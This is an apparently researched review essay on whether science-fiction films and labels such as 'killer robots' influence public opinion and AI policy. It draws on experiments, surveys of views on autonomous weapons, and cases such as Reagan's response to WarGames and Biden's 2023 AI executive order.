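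Ease of recall has a well-established effect on judgement, and there is some evidence that television can produce it. Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment in which Karyn Riddle varied how much violent television students watched and how vivid it was. Those who watched the most violence, in its most vivid form, gave higher estimates of crime. Kitzmann and Mistele also describe a study by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, in which people who recalled six examples of their own assertiveness rated themselves as more assertive than people who had struggled to recall twelve. By extension, one film that comes to mind at once could carry more weight than a dozen precedents that an analyst has to find in the archives.

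Drezner's argument explains which comparisons people make, but those comparisons may not determine which remedy they support. Someone who already fears AI may mention *Terminator* only as shorthand for that fear. Drezner's argument also implies that people will rely less on fiction as real AI incidents accumulate, and researchers could look for that change in speeches and news reports.

### Absorption in a story

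Readers who are deeply absorbed in a story may stop questioning it. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, measured absorption with 15 questions, such as whether the reader's mind had wandered. For the first three of their four experiments, undergraduates read about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers tended to think such violence was more common. They were also less critical. When 69 readers went back over the story to circle anything that seemed false, the more absorbed half circled about 4 things each and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11.

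Labeling the story as fact or fiction generally made little difference to how absorbed readers became or what they believed afterward. This would help explain how fictional evidence can influence people who know a film is invented. But about a third of the readers in the first experiment could not correctly say which label they had seen. The story was also adapted from a true account, which may have made the "fiction" unusually realistic. In the fourth experiment, readers had to confirm the label before they began, and the label still did not affect how absorbed they became.

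The first three experiments could not show that absorption changed anyone's beliefs, because Green and Brock had failed to control how absorbed people were. In the fourth, they used a story about a starving boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. Some participants read it normally, while others had to look for words too difficult for a child of about nine, which made them less absorbed. On beliefs that matched the story, such as the importance of loyalty, the distracted readers averaged 4.65 out of 7, compared with 4.86 for the normal readers and 4.50 for people who had not read it. This is evidence that absorption affects beliefs, though only slightly.

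Two questions in the mall experiments were close to policy questions. The story suggests that psychiatric patients should not go out unsupervised, and Green and Brock asked readers whether they agreed. Readers who were more absorbed in the story favored restrictions more, but the difference was borderline in the first experiment and unreliable in the next two. It became clear only when Green and Brock pooled the results, and even then it was the weakest of the four effects on belief. They did not ask readers to consider other remedies, such as better treatment or more security guards.

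Later work supports the general link between absorption and persuasion. In *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read about a gay man at his college fraternity reunion, and those who were more absorbed found the story more realistic. In a review of the research, Green and Appel (2024) write that stories change people "at least temporarily". A temporary change could help a proposal during a week of news coverage, but it would matter less to a committee that spends two years on a bill.

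### Horizon bias

*How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024) uses the term "horizon bias" for the tendency to believe that anything people can picture technology achieving is close at hand. The book attributes this bias to selective memory. People remember the moon landing and the eradication of smallpox, but forget the promises that came to nothing. The book compares them to a gambler who imagines that a casino's mystery prize is a Porsche, wins a steak dinner, forgets the Porsche and hurries back for the next draw. One of the book's main examples is the American "war on cancer", in which researchers in the early 1970s expected to defeat the disease within five years.

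Whatley and Agar add that the bias is particularly strong when someone lays out clear steps from the present to the imagined future. Tversky and Kahneman's work on scenarios gives this some indirect support, since a sequence of likely steps also makes people overrate the chance of reaching the end.

Horizon bias bears more directly on the choice of remedy than the other mechanisms do. Agar and colleagues argue that people prefer technological solutions because these "make fewer awkward requests of us". Thinking about low-carbon, lab-grown meat is more pleasant than thinking about how to persuade people to eat less meat. The time people spend on imagined technology then leaves less for social and political remedies.

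This kind of optimism can reverse the ranking of two remedies, which a stronger diagnosis often cannot do. In the earlier example, the expected loss is 60, remedy A has a net gain of 7, and remedy B costs 8 and removes 40% of the loss, or 24. But B might depend on a machine nobody has built. If the machine has a 90% chance of arriving in time, B's expected benefit is 21.6 and its net gain is 13.6, so B is better. If the chance is 30%, B's expected benefit is 7.2, which is less than its cost, so A is better. A government that estimates the chance at 90% when it is 30% will therefore reject the better remedy, even if it compares the two carefully.

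Agar and colleagues argue for horizon bias from examples and report no experiment. Those examples may also reflect selective memory, since broken promises are easy to collect. The larger samples of Fye and colleagues and of Mullins showed no general optimism about dates, at least for inventions that eventually arrived.

The AI example has also become less convincing. In March 2025 Whatley and Agar wrote that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had repeatedly postponed his promise of artificial general intelligence. By late 2026, forecasts by Legg and the AI Futures Project had made that goal look much closer.

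### Failing to imagine rare events

Stories can also correct people's tendency to neglect dangers they have never experienced. Kitzmann and Mistele cite Robert Kates's 1962 research on flood protection, in which he found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers worried about. Kates thought the inability to imagine a flood unlike any before was a major obstacle to preventing damage. A novel about a much larger flood might have helped those managers.

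The experiments on the conjunction fallacy do not rule out this possibility. They show that two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which estimate is wrong. One group of students gave a 3.1% chance to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake, while another gave 2.2% to deadly floods of every kind. If the first group was right, the second group's estimate was too low, and mentioning an earthquake had reminded people of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can usefully stimulate the imagination and establish that something is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Whatley and Agar likewise call it "sound advice" to think about neglected risks.

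Experimental evidence from criminal law supports this reply. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004), mock jurors considered a defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They gave it more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. This might have kept some jurors from dismissing a real possibility and led others to exaggerate a remote one. To tell which had happened, a court would need to know how many people share the DNA profile.

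Fiction can correct this neglect for only some rare events, because others make poor stories. Film-makers have returned to robot uprisings for decades, but they have much less use for the sudden extinction Bostrom describes, which has no warning, heroes or survivors. A government that relied on fiction to find the risks it had missed would still miss those that make dull films.

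## Do science-fiction films and labels change what the public wants?

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Since late 2012 a group of campaigners has called them "killer robots", a name that reminds many people of *The Terminator*. Because the weapons also have a plainer name, researchers have been able to test whether the science-fiction name changes what people think about a real policy.

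### The campaign and its name

Representatives of seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at a meeting in New York in October 2012. The coalition launched in London in April 2013 with a statement titled *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*. It called for an international treaty and national laws to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

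The statement gives several reasons, none of which depends on robots rebelling. A machine would lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians or decide whether an attack was proportionate. Nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer was responsible for an unlawful killing. Other countries might feel forced to build the weapons too, and leaders who risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, one of the campaign's spokespeople, said the weapons were "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". He worried that an enemy could hack, jam or fool them.

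Campaigners against autonomous weapons most likely proposed a ban because they had won bans before, not because of films. Several of their organisations had helped to win treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and in 1995 governments had banned blinding lasers before any army used them widely. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines, called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2011, more than a year before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots existed.

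Critics still accused the campaign of using popular culture to frighten people. Even some specialists who took the weapons seriously wondered how much of the public's fear came from Hollywood. ICDS (2018), an Estonian research centre, quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying he was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He asked whether people would fear the weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

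### How campaigners used science fiction

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), the political scientist Charli Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed key events in the campaign. She was interested in "constitutive" effects, in which stories shape what people regard as possible or normal rather than directly causing a particular decision.

The campaigners' coordinator, Mary Wareham, referred to science fiction in the titles of two 2014 articles, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". But Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, writes that the media and independent bloggers did most of the science-fiction framing. She also noticed that people on opposing sides used the silliness of such references to ease heated arguments and maintain a sense of belonging to the same nerdy group. Her conversations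 with campaigners suggested that they had chosen the term "killer robots" mainly to interest the media.

Interviews and observation are good evidence of what campaigners intended. They cannot show how the public responded, and for that Carpenter turned to surveys.

### An experiment with two labels

Kevin Young and Carpenter published their experiment in 2018 and describe it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for their views on autonomous weapons, using the phrase "killer robots" for some and more neutral language for others. They also asked which films and series people had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several that featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had the films fresh in their minds when asked about the weapons, and the other half answered them afterwards.

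The label had no significant effect on opposition to the weapons, and answering the film questions first had none across the whole sample. When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans are worried about the weapons themselves and that the campaign's language is unlikely to have caused the worry.

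An exploratory analysis that Carpenter published in 2013 had suggested the same. A majority supported a campaign to ban the weapons, whether the question used the campaign's own name, the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots", or called it a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons".

Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, also reports that military personnel, veterans and their families were more strongly opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. This counts against the view that opposition comes from people who know war only from films. However, a representative sample of this size can contain only a few active-duty troops.

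The result suggests that, on average, the label neither frightened people into supporting a ban, as critics of the campaign expected, nor made a serious subject sound like a comic book, as others expected. The second concern is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about *Terminator*. Some people may still have become more worried while others became less so, since those changes could cancel out in the average.

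A small effect could also have escaped notice. If about 500 people answer each version of a yes-or-no question, and opinion is fairly evenly divided, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If a label moved opinion by 2 or 3 points, the shift would probably not show up, but it could matter in a close vote.

A more basic limitation is that the neutral wording may not have been neutral. People who read about a weapon that chooses and kills people by itself may already think of *The Terminator*, so the word "robot" would add little. In that case, the experiment compared two groups that both had the film in mind. The experiment is good evidence that the campaign gained little support by choosing one name over another, but it cannot answer Scharre's question about a world without the films.

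### Why heavy viewers were more opposed

Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Answering the film questions first increased opposition further, but only among the most dedicated viewers.

This finding does not establish that the films turned these people against the weapons, because the researchers did not decide who watched what. People who choose to watch dozens of science-fiction films differ from other people in many ways, some of which could affect their views on weapons. For example, they may follow technology more closely and know more about how software fails. People who already distrust military machines may also enjoy films that portray those machines as dangerous.

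The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so if heavy viewers gave more hostile answers after the film questions, the questions themselves probably made the difference. That would be an effect of being reminded of films rather than of having watched them. The reminder could bring back scenes of machines killing people, or it could prompt fans to answer as they think fans should. It would explain only the extra opposition, since heavy viewers were more opposed even without the reminder.

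Even this smaller effect may be due to chance. Researchers who divide a sample into groups have more chances to find a difference somewhere, and the most dedicated viewers were a small group. The order of the questions could also have affected who counted as a heavy viewer, because someone who has just answered questions about robot weapons may remember more robot films.

Surveys on other subjects make it less likely that frightening films simply turn people against AI. University of Delaware researchers surveyed 1,900 American adults in March 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence* in UDaily, the university's news service. Among frequent science-fiction viewers, 67% thought more should be done to develop AI, compared with 55% of those who did not watch science fiction. The frequent viewers were also more likely to expect AI to benefit society. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found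 this surprising because films so often portray AI as a menace.

The Delaware survey has the same weakness as the result for heavy viewers, but in the opposite direction. It found the same 12-point gap between people who used voice assistants such as Siri and people who did not (63% against 51%), so an interest in gadgets could explain both gaps. Both surveys could also be right about the films, if viewers learn from them to welcome AI in general but distrust armed AI. Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment that assigns films to viewers.

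### Choosing the film for the viewer

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students in introductory social science classes to watch one of two science-fiction films. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his care robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a film of similar length and popularity about a man who says he has built a time machine. Afterwards the students rated how clear an idea they had of care robots, how well such robots fitted their principles and sense of themselves, and whether they would use one. They answered again online about 16 days later.

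The students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what care robots might do, by one point on a five-point scale, and the difference had barely shrunk at the second survey two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use one, either on the day of the film or at the second survey.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect of the film. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots suited them, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three steps (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives an increase in willingness of 0.30 points. The table lists this beside the film's overall effect. The third row is the total minus the first two rows.

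| Route from the film to willingness to use a robot | Same day | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer idea, then closer fit with oneself | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Direct effect of the film | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Other routes through the same two ratings | −0.17 | −0.22 |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Given the negative figures, something seems to have offset more than half of the indirect gain. One possible reason, according to Appel and colleagues, is that people who understand a new technology better may also find more to dislike in it. The indirect route is also weaker evidence than the overall comparison, because the researchers randomly assigned the films but not whether students felt that robots suited them. A student who already liked robots would have scored highly on both later ratings.

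The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a modest overall effect. It also used a friendly robot, and a film about a murderous one might have produced different results. Still, the best-supported finding is that a film can give people a lasting idea of what a machine is for without changing whether they want it.

A futuristic setting may even weaken a story's influence. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by Rapp and others in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world. They used this information less when the story was set in a fantastic world than when it was set in an ordinary one. This suggests that a realistic drama might persuade people more than science fiction about the same subject, which is a problem for the hypothesis that science fiction is especially persuasive.

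Dystopian fiction can change some political attitudes, though. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, although commentators had usually expected them to. The effect is on people's views of what citizens may do to a bad government, a central theme of many dystopias, so it is not evidence that a story about robots makes people prefer one robot law to another.

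### How to measure opinion about the weapons

The public's view of autonomous weapons may matter legally. The Martens clause of the 1899 Hague Convention appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience" in matters that no treaty covers. Human Rights Watch, the campaign's first coordinator, used the clause to argue that fully autonomous weapons were unacceptable. In 2016 Carpenter and another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, publicly disagreed about whether surveys supported this argument.

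Horowitz first asked a question like Carpenter's, and 48% of his American respondents opposed the weapons while 38% supported them. Support rose when he gave other respondents some context, for example that the weapons would protect American troops or would work better than the alternatives. He concluded that opposition depended on context and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

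Carpenter objected that Horowitz had used only arguments in the weapons' favour and had not told anyone that they might malfunction or kill civilians. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers. Horowitz replied that some respondents had read that autonomous weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a version in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that most people were opposed, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He added that answers to plain questions may be unstable, because most people know little about the subject, and that someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones without having any view on autonomy.

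Carpenter answered that conscience is about what people think is right, not what they think is useful. She wrote that Horowitz, by asking only about military advantage, had in effect asked people "to turn their consciences off".

Both had a point. Testing one-sided arguments can show that opinion moves, but not where it would end up after a real debate, in which people would hear about malfunctions as well as protecting troops. Still, if a sentence about protecting soldiers can change many people's answers, a campaign should be careful about claiming to speak for humanity. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, a notice of a cross-national experiment published in February 2026, points out that earlier experiments used mostly American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated support.

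The two sets of experiments also suggest that people respond more to an argument about consequences than to a label. Claims about what the weapons would do changed opinion, while a frightening name for the same weapons did not. Hou and colleagues found a similar contrast between vocabulary and warnings about AI. These were separate studies with different samples and questions, so their results are only roughly comparable.

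### What people can imagine and what they expect

Interviews can reveal influences that a survey question misses. Vicsek and Pinter asked Hungarian students to describe the worst and best futures with AI they could imagine, however unlikely, before asking what they thought would really happen. The students easily described the worst futures, which included wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people left with nothing to do "like in WALL-E". About a third used a film's name as shorthand, assuming the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of the best futures were brief and vague. One student said that healthcare and education "would be much better", with more security in every country.

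Although most of the students thought the films exaggerated, Vicsek and Pinter worry that the bad futures were detailed and the good ones sketchy. They call this difference an "imagination gap" and fear that it limits public debate, since people are unlikely to work towards a future they cannot describe.

An experiment on labels could easily miss this effect. Films could leave a person's opinion of autonomous weapons unchanged but still affect which other possibilities came to mind, and so which remedies the person thought to ask for. That is closer to the hypothesis about AI policy than a simple increase in fear would be. But Vicsek and Pinter did not ask the students to choose between policies, and people might find bad futures easier to describe even if they had never seen a film.

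### Opinion after the weapons arrived

Since the first of these surveys, autonomous drones have become a regular part of the war in Ukraine, and people no longer need films to picture them. In the years between, most people polled still opposed fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed their use and 22% favoured it, in a poll the campaign commissioned from Ipsos.

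More recent work shows that this opposition is quite specific. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, three of them lethal. In each group of three, the AI advised a human in one use, acted with a human's approval in another and acted alone in the third. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI became more independent. In every country, support was lowest for AI that killed without human control.

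Jungherr and colleagues found that principled opposition to killer robots mattered mainly for support of the fully autonomous lethal use. They had expected people with this objection to be suspicious of other military AI too, as they should be if the image of the killer robot dominated their thinking. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was whether people thought AI was beneficial in general. The researchers suggest that everyday experience of AI may matter more than fears about killer robots.

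They also found, against their expectations, that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. These people may have thought their country needed a dangerous technology if its rivals had it. The finding is a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a frightening picture leads to one particular remedy. Two people equally alarmed by the same film might want different policies, such as a ban or a bigger arsenal.

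### Press coverage without persuasion

The name "killer robots" may have helped attract press attention even if it persuaded nobody, because it gave headline writers much more to work with than "fully autonomous weapons". In 2013 The Economist headed an article on the subject "Terminator or Robocop?", and the following year a Wall Street Journal blog announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the United Nations", a reference to the second *Terminator* film. Young and Carpenter also note that news outlets illustrated articles about a possible treaty with a robot from the series.

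These examples show that journalists liked the imagery, but not that the campaign would have had less coverage without it. The campaign also had a Nobel laureate, experienced organisers and good timing, since a United Nations expert was due to report on the same weapons a month after the launch. Researchers could test the effect fairly by sending editors the same press release under two names and counting the replies. Researchers have already tested different kinds of message on American state legislators, and testing editors would be no harder.

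If the name did win coverage, that would support the hypothesis's claim about agenda attention. A campaign whose cause most people already favour has less need to persuade them than to get officials to put the subject on a crowded agenda, and steady headlines can help with that even if opinion doesn't change. The surveys of the public would then have found no effect because they covered the wrong audience. Editors choose among hundreds of stories a day, and a familiar film gives them a quick reason to pick one, whether or not the ban is better than other ways of controlling the weapons.

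## Do stories move legislators and governments?

Headlines help a campaign most when they reach people who can act on them. In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published a study of how issues come to the attention of the US federal government. It suggests that a story can get a proposal considered without making it look better than the alternatives.

### Remedies that wait for a problem

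Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model, in which organisations contain solutions in search of problems and, in a phrase Signé quotes, "decision makers looking for work". In Kingdon's own model, problems, policy ideas and politics form three largely independent streams. A disaster or a worrying statistic can draw officials' attention to a problem at any time. Civil servants, researchers and lobbyists develop their ideas separately, and elections change what leaders are willing to do.

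Attention shifts quickly in American politics, but solutions develop slowly (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Ideas circulate in what Kingdon called the "policy primeval soup" while specialists "soften" them, adjusting them until they are workable and enough people can accept them. An advocate who starts this work only when a problem makes the news will probably finish after interest has faded. Successful advocates therefore prepare a solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

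For example, a group that wants a licensing agency for AI could offer it as the answer to job losses, faked election videos or a disaster like one in a film. The group would present the agency as a response to the problem, but it would have chosen the agency first and then attached a problem to it.

On Kingdon's account, a film would work mainly in the problem stream. It might lead a minister to ask about a danger, and officials would then offer whatever remedy they had ready, which might look nothing like the film. The hypothesis about science-fiction imagery instead holds that the remedy itself benefits from resembling the film. Howlett et al. (2016) also warn that Kingdon's account is overwhelmingly about setting the agenda and does not simply carry over to later stages, such as adoption.

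### An experiment with 7,300 legislators

There is good evidence that stories can catch legislators' attention. In late 2021 the political scientists Schiff and Schiff, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email, all of which included an invitation to a webinar about AI that December. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website.

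Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Engagement was 30% higher among legislators who received a story than among those who received the control email. This is a relative increase, so if 10 of every 100 legislators had responded to the control email, 13 would have responded to a story. Stories worked about as well as expert information, which surprised the researchers because people in AI policy attach great importance to technical expertise. Emails about social and ethical effects did as well as emails about the economy and international competition.

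The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the emails very probably caused the difference. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their paper on the experiment, reports that they also registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards.

The stories in the experiment were not science fiction. One was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. The experiment therefore cannot show that a futuristic story works better than an ordinary one. A fact sheet did as well as a story, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of dull proposals. Part of the 30% may also have come from a weak control email that gave busy people little reason to click.

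A click is also much weaker evidence of support than a vote. The emails went to legislators' offices, so an aide may have done some of the clicking, and a legislator who attended the webinar could have left it opposed to every proposal. In another experiment, which he described to the Niskanen Center, Adam Zelizer used a more demanding measure, whether briefings changed legislators' positions on bills. Working for a caucus in a Southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met about 75 legislators, briefing each on four bills chosen at random. Zelizer tested information, not stories, but researchers could use his method to compare a briefing that opens with a film, one that opens with a real case and one that gives only the facts.

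The results from 2021 may not hold today. Legislators from states with no AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, and many more states have passed such laws since. Stories worked regardless of party in 2021, but *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes how AI policy seemed bipartisan at first and then began to divide the parties, so a story that one party has adopted may now put off the other.

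### Reagan and *WarGames*

No experiment has tested whether science fiction influences officials, so people who believe it does usually cite anecdotes about presidents. How much of a policy a film can explain depends on what the government would have done without the film. The government's earlier plans and the contents of the policy can help show this.

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into an American military computer, thinks he has found a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on its opening weekend, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). At a White House meeting that MEL Magazine dates to 8 June 1983, he described the plot at length to officials and members of Congress. According to the journalist Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the chairman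 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said that "the problem is much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, Reagan's question prompted a series of studies that led, 15 months later, to a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

Government documents add earlier events that the anecdote leaves out.

| Date | Event |
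|---|---|
| 1977 | A presidential directive, PD-24, sets policy for protecting telecommunications |
| 1981 | The Defense Department establishes a Computer Security Center inside the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* and questions Vessey |
| August 1983 | Officials from several departments begin rewriting PD-24 |
| September 1984 | Reagan signs NSDD-145, which replaces PD-24 |

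Presidents had been worrying about the subject for years. A 1970s directive described by the Federation of American Scientists ordered officials to move classified communications from microwave links to secure cables wherever they had confirmed a threat. The Computer Security Center was about two years old when the film made computer break-ins famous. In a November memo, the director of the NSA (1983) wrote that the recent publicity made it "an opportune time" to restate his commitment to computer security. As Kingdon would have expected, he used a burst of attention to promote work already under way.

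On 7 September 1983, a CIA official wrote a cover note for a draft of the new directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). The official wrote that the NSA had prepared the draft, and warned that it greatly widened the old policy by covering computers as well as telecommunications and that the NSA's proposed role was controversial.

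The addition of computers is the best evidence that the film affected the policy. The film is about computers, and the working group first met less than 12 weeks after Reagan asked his question. But the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives a technical reason for covering both telecommunications and computers, which is that the distinction between them was disappearing. The CIA note mentions neither the film nor the president's question. Vessey's quick answer also suggests that specialists knew about the problem before Reagan did.

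*WarGames* explains very little of what the directive required. Reagan created a steering group and a committee, made the NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of these systems, and set out who would review standards and budgets. The threats he listed were foreign states, terrorists and criminals. He gave no instructions about keeping computers from launching missiles, the danger at the film's climax. Between the draft and the final version, the steering group grew from four members to seven, adding the secretaries of state and the treasury and the attorney general. Rivalry between departments is a more likely reason for this expansion than the film.

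The film clearly got the president's attention, and it may well have hastened or broadened the directive. But the NSA supplied the remedy, which gave the NSA more power. Someone equally frightened by the film could have preferred to put a civilian agency in charge. In the Computer Security Act of 1987, Congress put a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards, in charge of setting security standards for unclassified government computers.

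New America also credits the film with helping to bring about a law against hacking, and reports that lawmakers saw clips from it at congressional hearings. The screenings show that somebody in Congress thought the film a useful illustration of hacking, but not that it changed any votes or that the members who watched discussed other ways to deter hackers.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The film explains even less in the more recent case. On 30 October 2023 Joe Biden signed a long executive order on AI. He and Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. Reed told Boak and O'Brien (*Biden signing new AI order*, 2023) that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Two days later Fortune (2023) turned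 this remark, probably half a joke, into a causal claim, writing that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order.

Most of the preparation for the order had nothing to do with the film. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, Reed was already running the administration's AI strategy that spring and consulting outside experts. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden's cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings. In June, before the film opened in July, Biden told a gathering of civil society advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. The order also built on voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies, and unions and civil rights groups were pressing it to deal with the harm AI was already doing.

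The order's contents match these influences better than they match the film's plot. The White House's later summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), lists safety and security alongside privacy, civil rights, consumers, workers, innovation and competition. A film about a rogue AI could at most account for the part on safety, which required developers of the most powerful systems to share their safety test results with the government. Nothing in the film would have suggested the order's trigger, which Oldenburg and Papyshev note was a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

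Real demonstrations of AI seem to have affected Biden more. Aides showed him fake pictures of himself and his dog, and he heard software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. Boak and O'Brien write that the possibility of fake images and sounds led him to prioritize labelling AI-made content. These demonstrations are more clearly linked to a particular remedy than either film is.

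Two anecdotes cannot show how often films influence presidents. Journalists repeat these stories because they involve a film, and nobody keeps a list of the films that presidents watched and did not act on. In both cases, the surviving evidence is consistent with a modest effect on attention and little or no effect on the choice of remedy.

### The same story in four countries

Governments also tell stories, and these may matter more than any one film. Scholars who study them often look for sociotechnical imaginaries, which Sheila Jasanoff defines as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Many people must share such a vision and institutions must sustain it, for instance by funding research or writing regulations, so a president's favourite film does not qualify.

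Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 official documents on AI strategy from China, the United States, France and Germany, grouping the recurring themes and tracing how they formed an argument. They found much the same argument in all four countries. It held that a technological revolution is coming whatever anyone does, that a country that falls behind will lose wealth and security, and that national leaders must take charge because nobody can be sure what the revolution will bring. They point out that the call for leadership fits badly with the claim that the revolution is inevitable, because an unstoppable force would leave leaders with little to decide.

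The four governments also described different futures. The Germans emphasised manufacturing and ethics, and the French emphasised health and the environment. The Trump administration promised that free markets and AI would help American workers. The Chinese government wanted AI to help maintain social order, partly by monitoring the public. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once governments have put money and prestige behind such visions, they come under pressure to deliver, which can make it hard to change course. They think the story also hides the possibility of doing without AI, and they quote the legal scholar Julia Powles, who complains that people try to fix AI systems but never consider "a different system or no system at all".

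This is persuasive evidence that governments presented the adoption of AI as settled, but weaker evidence that the story determined their policies, since four governments told nearly the same story and then chose different programmes. Much of the story may also have been an honest forecast. The expectation of great disruption has held up well since 2021, and if a forecast is sound, officials have good reason to spend less time on options that assume it is false.

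Science fiction plays only a small part in this evidence. Bareis and Katzenbach mention it as one source of popular ideas about AI, but the strategies drew on past industrial revolutions and international rivalry. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) likewise argues that common stories about AI limit what people discuss and decide, but he deliberately leaves out stories that are mainly fictional. This suggests that officials can narrow a debate without drawing on science fiction.

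### Does a vision in a manifesto reach the law?

Oldenburg and Papyshev try to connect visions to laws by looking in government policy for assumptions similar to those in the three manifestos they study. They object to the fixed risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, which rest on the assumption that lawmakers can identify dangers in advance. They also object to the computing threshold in Biden's order, under which larger systems count as more dangerous. They would prefer regulators to keep monitoring how systems perform in use and adjust the rules accordingly.

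A resemblance between a manifesto and a law does not show that one influenced the other. Lawmakers sorted medicines and machinery by risk long before anyone wrote a manifesto about AI, and officials may favour a computing threshold simply because they can measure computing power. Two of Oldenburg and Papyshev's examples also suggest that rival visions can coexist. They say Britain's AI Security Institute studies both catastrophic dangers and present harms. They also cite Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which companies, campaigners and others gave lawmakers conflicting accounts of what AI is and how far the law should control it.

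### Fifty-five analogies for AI

A single comparison can steer a debate. *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a parrot, a weapon, electricity and a slave. Some come from science fiction, but many do not. Maas argues that how suitable an analogy is depends on its purpose, and that people should notice when they are using one.

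Maas describes five stages at which analogies can affect policy. They first influence what inventors and investors work on. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels", for instance, may have kept engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its electric model. Analogies then affect which researchers study a technology, and later which of its effects get onto the political agenda. During policymaking, they make some remedies seem more natural than others. If officials think of AI as a product, they will probably turn to product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise while a developer is still building the system. Finally, analogies affect how courts apply the law. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders have compared them to an inspector who only takes measurements of art, which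 would imply that no illegal copying took place.

These examples make it plausible that a comparison can lead people to favour a remedy before anyone has examined it. But most of them don't show what officials would have done with a different analogy, or with none. Officials may also add an analogy after making a decision, to justify it. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong took this possibility seriously in his framework for studying analogies in foreign policy.

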